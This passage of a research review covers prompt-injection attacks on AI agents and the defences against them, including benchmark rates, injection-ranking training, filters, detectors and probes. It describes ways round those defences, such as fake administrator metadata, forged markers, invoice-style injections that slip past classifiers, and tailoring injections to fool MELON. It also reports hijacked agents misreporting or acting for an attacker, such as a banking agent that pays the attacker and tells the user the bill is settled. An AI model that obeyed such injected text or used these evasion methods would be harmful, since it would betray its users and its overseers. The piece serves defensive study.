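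The results also change with the set of attacks. Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 used an earlier version of the benchmark with 28 scenarios. Attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, with nine more scenarios and some changes to the testing, the rate for Opus 5 was 4.8%.

### Coding, computer use and browsing

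Anthropic also tests its models against attackers that adapt. It tests coding and computer use with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves through search, reinforcement learning and human advice. It tests browsing with attacks by professional red-teamers. The table gives the September results for models with reasoning turned on and without the detectors that look for injections in tool results. Each cell shows the success rate per attempt, then the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

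| Model | Coding, older Shade | Coding, newer Shade | Computer use | Browser |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31 of 40) | 56.87% (38 of 40) | 0.07% (2 of 14) | 2.64% (10 of 110) |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% (27 of 40) | 90.93% (40 of 40) | 0.18% (1 of 14) | 2.09% (7 of 110) |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7 of 40) | 19.47% (36 of 40) | 2.25% (4 of 14) | 0.28% (2 of 110) |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% (31 of 40) | 86.87% (40 of 40) | 2.50% (6 of 14) | 6.04% (18 of 110) |

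The two coding columns use the same 40 scenarios. Gray Swan trained the newer attacker for longer and on more varied attacks, and the success rate against Opus 5 rose from 2.68% to 90.93%. The first figure alone would have made Opus 5 look nearly safe as a coding agent. Anthropic regards the newer attacker as a stress test because Gray Swan trained it on the same scenarios used in the test. It is unclear how well the attacker would do in a software project not included in its training.

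Most of the answers in Fable 5.1's coding tests came from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, because the software passes it any request that a filter suspects involves hacking. Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests in the test with the older Shade. With the newer Shade it answered about 64%, including every request that led to a successful attack. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to one. This is encouraging, but the filter may have passed on the most dangerous attacks and left Fable 5.1 with those that were easier to resist. The combined rate is the relevant one for a user, because the product switches between models in the same way.

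Anthropic's safeguards greatly reduced the success of attacks in some tests. Turning on the detectors cut the newer Shade's success rate against Fable 5.1 to 12.80%, but at least one attack still succeeded in 36 of the 40 scenarios. In the browser test, combining the detectors with a second filter that blocks dangerous actions stopped every attack on Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.

Anthropic has since released newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published later in September, it did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test reported.

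### Why the rates are hard to compare

Each setting in the table had a different attacker, so differences along a row don't establish that computer use is the safest setting and coding the most dangerous. In coding, Shade trained against earlier Claude models and then attacked the new ones without further training. In computer use, it optimised its attacks directly against the test cases. It had 200 attempts per scenario in both settings. The browser attacks came from people who had developed them against Claude Opus 4.7, and each scenario got only ten attempts.

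The July card shows how uneven one model's results can be. These are rates per attempt with reasoning on and no safeguards.

| Model | Coding | Computer use | Browser |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |
| Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |

Mythos 5 resisted attacks very well in coding but poorly in the browser. The attackers differed between the two settings, which could explain part of the gap. But Sonnet 5 resisted the same browser attacks over 99% of the time, so Mythos 5 had a real weakness there that didn't show up in its coding result.

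Comparing a column with its counterpart in the September table is risky too. The rate for Opus 5 in coding rose from 0.56% to 2.68% although the model hadn't changed. The most likely reason is that the September test included the switch to Opus 4.8, which answered 57% of the requests. Sonnet 5 never switches to another model, and its rate stayed the same.

Gray Swan later found that runs labelled in the July card as having no reasoning had in fact used it. With the setting corrected, the attack success rate against Opus 5 in computer use without reasoning was 3.57%, not 0.39%. With reasoning it was 0.18%, so turning reasoning off seems to make this model much easier to hijack through a graphical interface. Against the newer coding attacker, however, Opus 5 did slightly worse with reasoning than without.

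### What repeated attempts add

The July result for Opus 5 in computer use is a good example of why a rate per attempt can mislead. Shade made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, 2,800 in all, and 0.54% of them succeeded, which is about 15. If every attempt had the same independent chance, the probability of at least one success in a scenario would be

1 − (1 − 0.0054)^200 ≈ 66%.

Shade should then have broken about nine of the 14 scenarios, but it broke only one. All of its roughly 15 successes came from that scenario, where the success rate was about 7.5%.

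So 0.54% doesn't describe any of the scenarios. An attacker who found the weak scenario would have an even chance of succeeding within about nine attempts, while an attacker in one of the others might try hundreds of times without success. Even 200 failures in a row don't prove that a scenario is safe, because the true success rate could still be as high as about 1.5% per attempt.

An older model shows the same pattern less strongly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, in which strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been about 38% within ten attempts and 99% within 100. The shortfall at 100 suggests that the early successes came from easier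 cases and most later attempts were on much harder ones.

Reports of falling attack rates sometimes mix the success rate for a single attempt with the rate over many attempts. In Anthropic's February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6, as summarised by the website Superalign, no attack on a coding agent succeeded, even with 200 attempts. Against an agent using a graphical interface, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts. With safeguards on, the 200-attempt rate was 57.1%.

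Comparing that 78.6% with Opus 5's 0.54% would greatly exaggerate the progress, because the first figure is the share of scenarios in which attacks succeeded and the second is the share of attempts. Since 78.6% matches 11 scenarios out of 14, the earlier test probably had 14 scenarios, like the later one. If so, the fair comparisons are 17.8% with 0.54% of attempts, and 11 scenarios with one. The improvement is still large, although Shade may have changed between the two tests.

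Anthropic gives the example of an email sent to a thousand inboxes. Even at Fable 5.1's benchmark attack success rate of 0.1%, the email would hijack one agent on average.

### Attacks on real users

All of these figures come from tests. There is much less evidence of harm to real users. Security researchers carried out several of the best-known attacks on real products as demonstrations, including Rehberger's attack on Claude Computer Use, Trail of Bits' on Gemini and Aim Labs' on Microsoft 365 Copilot.

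The incident counts behind OWASP's 2026 ranking are also low. Real attackers have a harder job than contestants because they usually can't see the conversation and may be noticed if they try repeatedly.

But incident counts include only discovered attacks, and most of the successful attacks in Dziemian and colleagues' contest left no sign in the agent's reply. A user who misses a contract deadline because a hijacked agent marked the email about it as read would probably blame the agent's carelessness or their own. The low count is fairly good evidence that prompt injection hasn't yet caused many large, visible losses, but it is weak evidence about small thefts and unnoticed sabotage.

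## Training models to rank instructions by source

Differences in training may explain why some models resist injection better than others. The training aimed most directly at injection teaches a model to weight instructions by their source, so that the user's request outranks instructions on a hotel page.

### The instruction hierarchy

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) argued in *The Instruction Hierarchy* that injections work because models often give a stranger's text the same priority as the developer's system prompt. They proposed ranking the system prompt highest, then the user's messages, and tool results lowest.

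The model should still follow a lower-ranked instruction that is consistent with the higher-ranked ones. If the developer has set up a car-sales assistant and the user asks it to speak Spanish, it should do so. If the user tells it to sell a car for $1, it should ignore the instruction, or refuse if it can't otherwise continue.

The researchers automatically generated training examples of instructions the model should follow and instructions it should ignore. For the first kind, a language model wrote a request with several parts, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, and split it up. The researchers placed the parts at different levels of the ranking and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For the second kind, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the instructions. They also trained a second model to write injections for web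 search results.

After this training, GPT-3.5 Turbo resisted attacks up to 63% better than a version trained without these examples. It also resisted injections in the results of other tools, although the training covered only web browsing. Stating the ranking in the system prompt without the training was much less effective.

*The Instruction Hierarchy* defines three main levels. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends these to five and makes the loss depend on the severity of a violation, on the view that overriding a higher-level rule does more harm.

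### StruQ and SecAlign

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) uses only two levels, instruction and data. Ordinary software puts them in separate parts of the input, divided by reserved tokens, and deletes any copies of those tokens from the data. It repeats the deletion until none are left, because removing one copy can join the text on either side to form a new one.

The model then learns from a mixture of examples, about half of which are ordinary. In the rest, the data contains a second instruction, sometimes after a made-up answer and forged markers. The target answer always responds only to the real instruction.

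One example comes from Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*. The instruction asks for a Python function that performs the task in the data. The data describes checking whether a number is prime, and an attacker has added a question about whether dinosaurs exist. Let *x* be this whole input, *y*ᵥᵥ the wanted answer (the function) and *y*ₗ the unwanted one (a reply about dinosaurs). StruQ's loss is

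*L* = −log *p*(*y*ᵥᵥ | *x*).

The unwanted answer doesn't appear in it. The SecAlign paper argues that this is a weakness, because a language model has so many possible answers that making one more likely need not make a particular other one unlikely. SecAlign therefore trains on both answers. According to *May I have your Attention?* (2025), it uses direct preference optimisation, a method that developers also use to teach models which of two answers people prefer. The loss is

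*L* = −log σ( β log [*p*(*y*ᵥᵥ | *x*) / *p*₀(*y*ᵥᵥ | *x*)] − β log [*p*(*y*ₗ | *x*) / *p*₀(*y*ₗ | *x*)] ).

*p*₀ is the model before this training, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the loss responds to changes from the original model. The loss falls when the function becomes more likely than it was before training, or when the dinosaur reply becomes less likely. The table shows the calculation for this example, using invented numbers and β = 0.1.

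| Stage of training | log *p* of the function | log *p* of the dinosaur reply | StruQ's loss | SecAlign's loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | −20 | −5 | 20 | 0.69 |
| Function becomes more likely | −12 | −5 | 12 | 0.37 |
| Dinosaur reply also becomes less likely | −12 | −25 | 12 | 0.06 |

In the second row, StruQ's loss has fallen a long way, but the dinosaur reply is still about 1,100 times as likely as the function. The change from the second row to the third fixes this, and only SecAlign's loss rewards that change. The problem would also disappear if StruQ's loss reached zero, but training rarely gets that far. SecAlign also needs no human ratings, because it is always clear which of the two answers is safe.

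StruQ held the success rate of every handwritten attack to 2% or less on two 7-billion-parameter models. The rate for forged markers with slight misspellings, like those Chang and colleagues later used against agents, fell from 96% to 1%. But GCG strings still succeeded 58% of the time on one model and 56% on the other. SecAlign reduced the success rate of handwritten attacks to zero and of most optimised attacks to below 10%, although its training included only two simple handwritten forms. In both studies, the models gave single answers about short passages and did not act as agents.

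*May I have your Attention?* later attacked defences of this kind with methods that exploit the model's architecture. Meta SecAlign is an improved version with 70 billion parameters. Its developers described it as the first open model of commercial quality with a built-in defence against injection, and as more robust than existing industry products, especially for agents. Nasr and colleagues then used an adaptive attack to raise the success rate against it from 2% to 96%. The less conspicuous rewrites in *CODEL* also more than tripled the success rate, although nobody had optimised them against the model.

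### Attackers that learn during training

Yang and colleagues, who made those rewrites, think a model trained on a fixed set of injections learns what they look like: abrupt commands, unrelated to the task, to act immediately. The alternative is to keep changing the attacks as the model improves.

OpenAI did this on a large scale with GPT-Red, an attacking model that it keeps internal. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe the training as self-play, in which attacker and defenders learn by competing with each other. A round works like this:

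1. The software chooses a task, a defending model, a place where the attacker may write (such as the body of an email) and a goal, such as stealing a password.
2. The attacker drafts an injection, tries it on the defender, reads what happened and revises it.
3. The software rejects the final version if it breaks the rules, for example by changing something that a real attacker couldn't reach.
4. The defender encounters the injection partway through its task.
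5. The attacker earns a reward if it achieves its goal. The defender earns one for resisting and finishing the user's task. Training adjusts both models accordingly.

The attacker often settled on a narrow set of tricks when trained against a single defender, but training against many defenders made it look for each one's particular weakness. It began with crude commands to ignore earlier instructions and later discovered fake reasoning, which Ye and colleagues found independently. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), a shorter summary, reports that the finished attacker broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios modelled on Dziemian and colleagues' contest, compared with 13% for human attackers.

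After GPT-Red's own training had ended, OpenAI used it to write injections for training GPT-5.6. Earlier versions of GPT-Red had helped to train GPT-5.6's predecessors. OpenAI similarly retrained the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas after automated testing uncovered a new class of injection.

CoDeL, the defence proposed in *CODEL*, replaces the trained attacker with a search. A language model proposes when to inject, what approach to take and how to word the injection. The search favours injections that succeed and take effect late, measuring delay as the number of turns between the agent reading the payload and first departing from the user's task. After each round of searching, the defender trains on the attacks that still worked. The defender's reward has separate terms for safety and for progress on the task, so it can't earn the full reward by abandoning the task. Attack success fell from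 36.4% to 4.2%.

CoER also trains attacker and defender together ("co-evolution"), but the larger drop in attack success came from a later stage of imitation training. Joint training cut an adaptive attacker's success rate from 41.3% to 25.8%. Zhang and colleagues then had their trained attackers challenge two stronger models, kept 5,760 runs in which those models finished the task safely, and trained the defender to imitate those runs, which cut the rate to 0.2%. Controlled comparisons showed that this last stage benefited both from starting with the jointly trained defender and from using its opponents to collect the examples.

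Even a model trained well to rank instructions by source depends on correct source labels. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) warns that once the surrounding software labels text as privileged, the model's training makes that text more influential. GPT-Red exploited a similar weakness in an agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It added fake metadata marking its message as coming from a trusted administrator, and the agent cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. Better training on ranking sources would not have helped if the agent couldn't tell who had sent the message.

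### GPT-5.6's results

On August 3, 2026, OpenAI updated the GPT-5.6 system card with results from GPT-Red's attacks on all three variants of the model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that direct injections succeeded about 0.05% of the time against Sol, the flagship. Indirect injections succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, the smallest.

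OpenAI's GPT-Red summary gives the same 0.05% for Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) puts the previous level of resistance to indirect attacks at 96.23%, which implies a 3.77% attack success rate. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) defines the measure as successful attacks divided by all queries to the defender, so these are rates per attempt.

The direct rate is about 75 times lower than the indirect one, but the tests differed in more than the attacker's position. The direct test used an updated version of the kind of task OpenAI trains its models on, with better grading to remove ambiguous cases. The indirect test used scenarios like those in the public contest, which differed from GPT-Red's training. Familiarity with the direct test therefore probably explains some of the gap.

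The rest may reflect a difference in difficulty. In a typical direct test, the system prompt sets an explicit rule, such as never revealing a PIN, and the user tries to get the model to break it. The model can compare the two messages and follow the higher-ranked one. The hotel agent has no rule against forwarding booking confirmations, so it has to judge whether the user would want this one forwarded, and a good injection gives it a reason to think so.

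Low average failure rates can also hide weak spots. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks, then tested it on the stronger half and on types of task left out of training. Its resistance ranged from just over 50% to 89%, though grading errors account for some of the failures. In the system card's older test, Sol resisted 91.0% of known attacks in search results and function calls, up from 42.3% for GPT-5.1.

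With the next model, GPT-6 Astra, the success rate of indirect injections by OpenAI's own attacker, GPT-Red, fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the chance of a success within 15 attempts fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, with Astra's safeguards turned on. The two measures aren't equivalent, but the proportionally smaller drop on Gray Swan's benchmark suggests that training against GPT-Red helps less against other attacks.

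### Jailbreaks

Refusal training, the usual defence against jailbreaks, teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Circuit breakers, introduced by Andy Zou and colleagues in 2024, train the model to divert the internal activity that leads to harmful output, so that it stops producing a coherent answer even if a jailbreak has got past its refusals.

Both methods can help only when the injected content is itself harmful, such as a request to write malware, so they miss most injections. In the StruQ paper's version of the résumé attack, the applicant hides an instruction to print "10", the top score, which gives a model no reason to refuse.

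It is less clear whether ranking instructions helps against jailbreaks. The 2024 instruction-hierarchy model resisted them over 30% better than the comparison model, even though the added training data contained no jailbreaks. The researchers took this as a sign that the model had learned the hierarchy. But they had put the jailbreaks in the system message, which ranks highest, so the hierarchy gave the model no reason to disobey them. More likely, the model had learned to distrust text that looks like an attack, which would also explain why it became more likely to refuse harmless requests worded like jailbreaks.

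Newer results also suggest that a model can become more resistant to injections without becoming much more resistant to jailbreaks. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted injections clearly better than its predecessors but resisted jailbreaks only about as well as GPT-5.5. Wallace and colleagues say GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks. OpenAI extended its robustness training for Astra, which improved against both, including jailbreaks from models that had supplied none of its training data. Training against a learning attacker therefore seems to work for jailbreaks if the developer includes them, with a reward based on how harmful the answer is.

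### Screenshots

Software can label a whole screenshot as a tool result, but it can't put role markers around a hotel review inside the image. StruQ's filter doesn't help either, because it deletes reserved tokens from text and an image contains none. The model has to work out from the layout which words a third party wrote.

The 2024 instruction hierarchy covered only text. The written version the researchers used for comparison also ranked images, placing instructions in them above text from tools. A screenshot is both an image and a tool result, so this ranking would give an attacker's banner more authority in a screenshot than in text returned by a tool.

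StruQ, SecAlign, CoDeL and CoER also worked with text, so they give no direct evidence on whether such training helps with on-screen injections. The best test would present the same injections as text and as images to a model that had received such training only on text. Two earlier results suggest that what a model learns from text carries over only partly to images. The virus-warning pop-up deterred an agent much more when it also arrived as text, and two models in Dziemian and colleagues' contest were most vulnerable in computer use, though the scenarios differed in other ways.

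OpenAI gave GPT-Red an image generator and had it place attacks in advertisements, comments and scanned documents, rather than relying on transfer. In one case, it produced a realistic coffee-shop receipt printed with an address for stolen data. Wallace and colleagues say this training was less extensive than the text training, and the August rates don't separate the two.

The banners and receipts used in training contain instructions that a person could read. An adversarial image can work without a readable instruction for the model to rank, so there is little reason to expect this training to protect against it.

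### Backdoors

In Chen, Li and colleagues' experiments, StruQ and SecAlign stopped most ordinary injections, but a planted trigger still worked in nearly every phishing case. Their training losses change the model's behaviour on the training inputs and on others it treats similarly, none of which contained the trigger. The poisoned data had taught the model to treat the trigger as an exception, so learning to ignore ordinary injections didn't change its response to the trigger.

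An attacker trained with rewards for successful attacks could in principle discover the trigger. But a search for persuasive text is unlikely to arrive at one exact greeting in one exact format, and the attacker gets no feedback when it is close. Some backdoors also give the model no instruction to rank, such as one triggered by a hotel chain's name alone.

### What the training costs

The training examples for the 2024 instruction hierarchy treated any instruction in a tool result as one to ignore, which came close to a blanket ban on following such instructions. Wallace and colleagues presented this as a simplification to refine later. When harmless instructions came from other sources in the ranking, their model followed them nearly as often as the comparison model did, except in two sets of deliberately borderline requests.

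StruQ had little effect on general usefulness. A judge model compared answers from two models with those of a reference model. With StruQ, it preferred the first model's answers 67.6% of the time, up from 67.2% without it, and the second model's 78.7% of the time, down from 80.0%. However, general tests of answer quality provide little evidence of how models handle documents whose instructions the user wants followed. Zverev and colleagues' models, for instance, answered fewer legitimate questions after learning to separate instructions from data.

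Newer methods penalise this kind of failure directly. CoER's defender gets its full reward only for finishing the task safely, and receives a small penalty if it stays safe but doesn't finish. When no attack was present, it completed 80.5% of tasks, up from 77.9% before training. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6's normal capabilities were unaffected and that the company tested specifically for unnecessary refusals.

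These results are encouraging, but they depend on what the tests require. Some of CoER's tasks come from AgentDojo, where an agent can score well even if it is too suspicious of a support ticket or a README.

The opposite mistake, following an attacker's instruction, is harder to train away. When a user asks an agent to follow a README, its steps carry the user's authority, and a step an attacker adds comes from the same source as the others.

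## Prompts, filters and detectors

Training a model requires access to its weights, which most developers of agents lack because they rent a model from another company. They instead protect the agent by changing the prompt or by checking what the agent reads before it acts. Papers introducing these defences often reported near-perfect results, but adaptive attacks have since overturned most of them.

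### Changing the prompt

Spotlighting usually means wrapping untrusted text in delimiters and instructing the model in the system prompt never to follow instructions between them. Sandwiching means repeating the user's request after the untrusted text.

Nasr and colleagues explain that both methods are based on the assumption that an injection distracts the model from the user's task. They therefore do little against an injection presented as a step in that task, like the one on the hotel page.

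An even simpler defense is a reminder, one sentence before each tool result that tells the agent not to carry out instructions in it. Ma and colleagues found that it lowered the success rate of AgentDojo's standard attack from 58.6% to 39.3% on GPT-4o-mini, and from 22.6% to 4.9% on the newer DeepSeek-V4-Flash. DeepSeek completed as many ordinary tasks with the reminder as without it. The reminder also lowered the success rate of AutoDojo's adaptive injections on DeepSeek from 16.5% to 5.9%.

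### Filtering what the agent reads

PIGuard, Meta's PromptGuard and a detector from Protect AI are small language models fine-tuned to tell known attacks from ordinary text. In their tests, Ma and colleagues split each tool result into sentences, ran the detector on each one, and deleted those it flagged before the agent read the rest. DataFilter uses a larger model that receives both the user's request and the tool result, and returns the result with any injected instructions removed.

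These classifiers mostly learn to recognize commands addressed to an AI. In one example from Ma and colleagues, a user asks a banking agent to pay a bill that an attacker has altered. The standard injection is written as a message to the AI assistant, and PIGuard deletes nearly all of it. AutoDojo's version looks like part of an invoice, with a small verification fee and a notice that the payee's account has changed. No sentence reads as a command, so PIGuard lets the whole bill through. The agent pays the attacker and tells the user that it has settled the bill.

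This attack was easier because the user's request left the agent to get the amount and the payee from the document. On GPT-4o-mini with PIGuard, AutoDojo succeeded in 17.3% of cases where the user had specified everything and in 54.2% where the user had told the agent to follow whatever instructions the content contained, though there were only 24 cases of the second kind.

Filters also delete text that the agent needs. With PIGuard, the share of ordinary tasks that DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed fell from 89.5% to 45.6%. On AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks, Protect AI's detector reduced GPT-4o-mini's completion rate from 46.7% to 1.7%. A low attack success rate is hard to interpret without the completion rate, because an agent that can do almost nothing is also hard to hijack.

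False alarms are a problem even for a much better filter because attacks are rare. Suppose one tool result in 10,000 contains an injection, and a filter catches 95% of injections while flagging 1% of harmless results. In a million results, it would flag 95 of the 100 attacks and about 10,000 harmless results, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real. Companies therefore often use a cheap filter only to decide which results a slower, more expensive model should examine.

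### Watching what the text does to a model

Other detectors give the suspicious text to a model and check whether the model's behaviour changes. DataSentinel uses a canary test, which instructs a detecting model to repeat a secret word and ignore the text that follows. If the model fails to repeat the word, the text has probably diverted it, and DataSentinel flags the text as an injection. Its developers trained the detecting model to be especially easy to divert.

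MELON runs the agent twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a harmless one to summarise the tool results. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from the tool results and not from the user. In the hotel example, if the agent forwards the booking confirmation even when its only task is to summarise web pages, text on a page must have prompted it.

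MELON has an advantage over a classifier because it doesn't need to recognise attack text. But it relies on the injection having the same effect in both runs, and an attacker who knows about the second run can write an injection that works only in the first.

### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

Three of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked rely on training. The four kinds of attacker worked like this:

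- A gradient-based attacker ran GCG.
- A reinforcement-learning attacker was a language model that proposed an attack, saw the response and a score, and revised its attempt over five rounds.
- A search attacker kept a pool of candidates. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote the promising ones, and another model graded the results from 1 to 10. Each case allowed up to 800 queries.
- More than 500 people entered an online contest with $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it read their injections.

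The researchers chose the attackers they thought most likely to beat each defence and used different benchmarks, so the table isn't a ranking. It leaves out the human attackers. The rates for the two injection prompts and the four filters are for agents running Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Defence | Method | Tested against | Attacker | Attack success rate, per test case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotlighting | Prompt | Injections | Search | 99% |
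| Sandwiching | Prompt | Injections | Search | 95% |
| RPO | Prompt optimised to resist jailbreaks | Jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning | 98% (96% with gradients) |
| Circuit breakers | Training | Jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Training | Injections | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign | Training | Injections | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI | Filter | Injections | Search | 90% |
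| PromptGuard | Filter | Injections | Search | 94% |
| Model Armor (Google) | Filter | Injections | Search | 90% |
| PIGuard | Filter | Injections | Search | 71% |
| DataSentinel | Canary test | Injections | Reinforcement learning | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Second run | Injections | Search | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

The attack on DataSentinel had to get past the detector and make the target model do the wrong task, such as labeling messages as spam or normal when the user had asked whether they were positive or negative. The successful text redefined the model's task so that a negative message counted as spam, and it contained no instruction to abandon that task.

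The first figure for MELON comes from attacks on Llama 3.3 70B, found by a search that had no information about the defence. Some of these injections happened to work only in the run with the user's real request. When the researchers described MELON to the search model, it soon began adding a condition that any system only summarising the file should ignore the instructions, which made the second run look harmless.

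Nasr and colleagues compared people with the search program on 29 scenarios both had attempted. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours people, because hundreds of them could try each scenario independently and the search had only one run. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

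### What a fixed test set hides

The original papers had mostly tested their defences on fixed lists of known attacks, or with general-purpose optimisers not adapted to the defence. Developers often use the same kinds of attack to design and test a defence, so a good score may show only that the defence recognises those attacks. A system that has partly memorised its examples can still be useful in other areas of machine learning, but an attacker will look for the cases that the examples left out. Nasr and colleagues observe that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break.

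A fixed test can also make a defence look effective when the model itself resists the attack. AgentDojo's standard attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so that test couldn't show whether adding Spotlighting helped. The search attack succeeded in 75% of cases against GPT-5 Mini alone and in 47% with Spotlighting. This doesn't fit the researchers' conclusion that prompting defences offer no improvement over an undefended model. The difference might be due to chance, since the search results vary a lot between runs, but it is large enough to justify repeating the test. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting made almost no difference (the attack succeeded in 100% of cases without it and 99% with it).

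### How strong a test attacker should be

Nasr and colleagues assume a strong attacker, as is customary in computer security. They don't consider a defence secure if a day on a cluster of graphics processors is enough to break it. On this view, a failed attack never proves that a defence works, because a better attacker may still break it.

Anthropic agrees that fixed tests give a false sense of security, but says its own adaptive tests deliberately favour the attacker. The test attacker optimises against the exact scenarios in the test and gets many attempts at each, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know how the target is set up and risks detection with every attempt. Ma and colleagues make a similar point about the 12-defence study, whose attackers received the defence's internal scores and the agent's reasoning. They think the study shows which defences can be broken in principle,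 and that a test with less feedback would better indicate how defences perform in practice.

The weaker attacker achieved much less. AutoDojo's highest success rate against PIGuard was 28.0%, on GPT-4o-mini, compared with 10.5% on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 0.8% on Claude Haiku 4.5. But AutoDojo tried only six new injections for each goal, so an attacker doesn't need hundreds of revisions to turn a filter's perfect score into a mediocre one. Extra feedback doesn't always help the attacker. When Ma and colleagues gave their optimiser PIGuard's scores and the reason for each failure, its success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%, because it focused on getting past the filter and wrote injections that were less persuasive to the agent.

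The human contest gives some idea of how much work a defence adds for an attacker. Participants attacked the same scenario with and without each defence, and did not know which version they were attacking. The table shows the share of submissions that succeeded for some of the models.

| Defence | Model | Without the defence | With the defence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotlighting | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.8% | 43.7% |
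| Spotlighting | Grok 4 | 10.9% | 2.7% |
| PromptGuard | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.3% | 23.8% |
| MELON | Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning | 11.1% | 0.4% |
| MELON | GPT-5, low reasoning | 1.9% | 2.4% |

Spotlighting and PromptGuard are unlikely to have made Gemini easier to attack. The increases in attack success probably reflect differences in the participants' skill or persistence. MELON's effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro is harder to explain this way because it is so large. At the measured rates, an attacker would need about 250 tries per success with MELON, compared with nine without it. Someone with a test account could make that many tries in an afternoon, but someone who can only post a hotel review could not.

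A developer deciding whether an agent may handle untrusted text and a bank account at the same time should use the strong attacker's results, which show that no defence in the study is good enough for that. However, those results greatly understate how many ordinary attacks a filter stops. PIGuard blocked all of AgentDojo's standard injections on all five models that Ma and colleagues tested, and Nasr and colleagues themselves recommend detectors as a limited extra layer against unsophisticated attackers.

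### Re-running the agent on cleaned text

Stopping the agent whenever a detector raises an alarm disrupts a lot of legitimate work. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that MELON raised false alarms in 23.7% of harmless AgentDojo tasks on GPT-4o. Like MELON, the paper's own method re-runs the agent, but it deletes the suspicious text and lets the agent continue.

Each time a tool returns a result, AgentSentry pauses before the agent's next action and makes trial runs in which no tool call takes effect. One trial replaces the user's request with a question about whether the tool result tries to direct the agent, and the model quotes any passages that do. The software deletes those passages and runs the agent again with the user's real request. Let *a* be the action the agent was about to take, *u* the user's request, *r* the tool result and *r′* the cleaned version. The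 main score is

*S* = *p*(*a* | *u*, *r*) − *p*(*a* | *u*, *r′*),

where *p* is the share of trial runs in which the agent chooses *a*. If the agent was about to forward the booking confirmation and no longer does so after the deletion, *S* = 1 − 0 = 1. If it was about to open the second hotel's page and still does, *S* = 1 − 1 = 0. A positive score, confirmed by a similar comparison without the user's request, counts as a takeover. AgentSentry also watches for influence that builds up over several steps.

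The table gives results on GPT-4o, averaged over three families of fixed attack.

| Defence | Attack success rate, per test case | User's task completed under attack | False alarms on harmless tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 26.2% | 50.4% | – |
| MELON | 1.0% | 30.3% | 23.7% |
| AgentSentry | 0.0% | 74.1% | 2.1% |

The gain in completed tasks is impressive and doesn't depend much on the attacker's skill. The zero attack success rate is less impressive, since MELON came close to it on the same attacks and later failed against adaptive ones. These figures don't cover adaptive attacks, which Zhang and colleagues examined separately. An adaptive attacker could probably best exploit the step where the model quotes the passages meant to direct it. AgentSentry deliberately doesn't treat a factual claim as an attempt at control just because it mentions a possible action, and AutoDojo's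 false invoice consists mainly of such claims.

### Probes on a model's internal activity

A probe is a cheaper detector because it reuses computation that the agent's model has already done. Just before the agent acts, the software takes the list of numbers *h* that represents the model's internal state at one layer and computes

score = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*),

where training has set the weights *w* and the constant *b*, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. A score above a threshold, such as 0.5, raises an alarm. The developer must have access to the model's internal state, so someone who rents a model can't add a probe.

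Probes have looked almost perfect in standard tests. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case, so guessing gives 0.5. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found that standard probes scored 0.97 to 1.00 on six open models. But a classifier that used only the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts, with no access to the model, scored 0.91 to 0.98. Injections in AgentDojo appear at predictable points and make tool results longer, so a probe can score well by learning those patterns.

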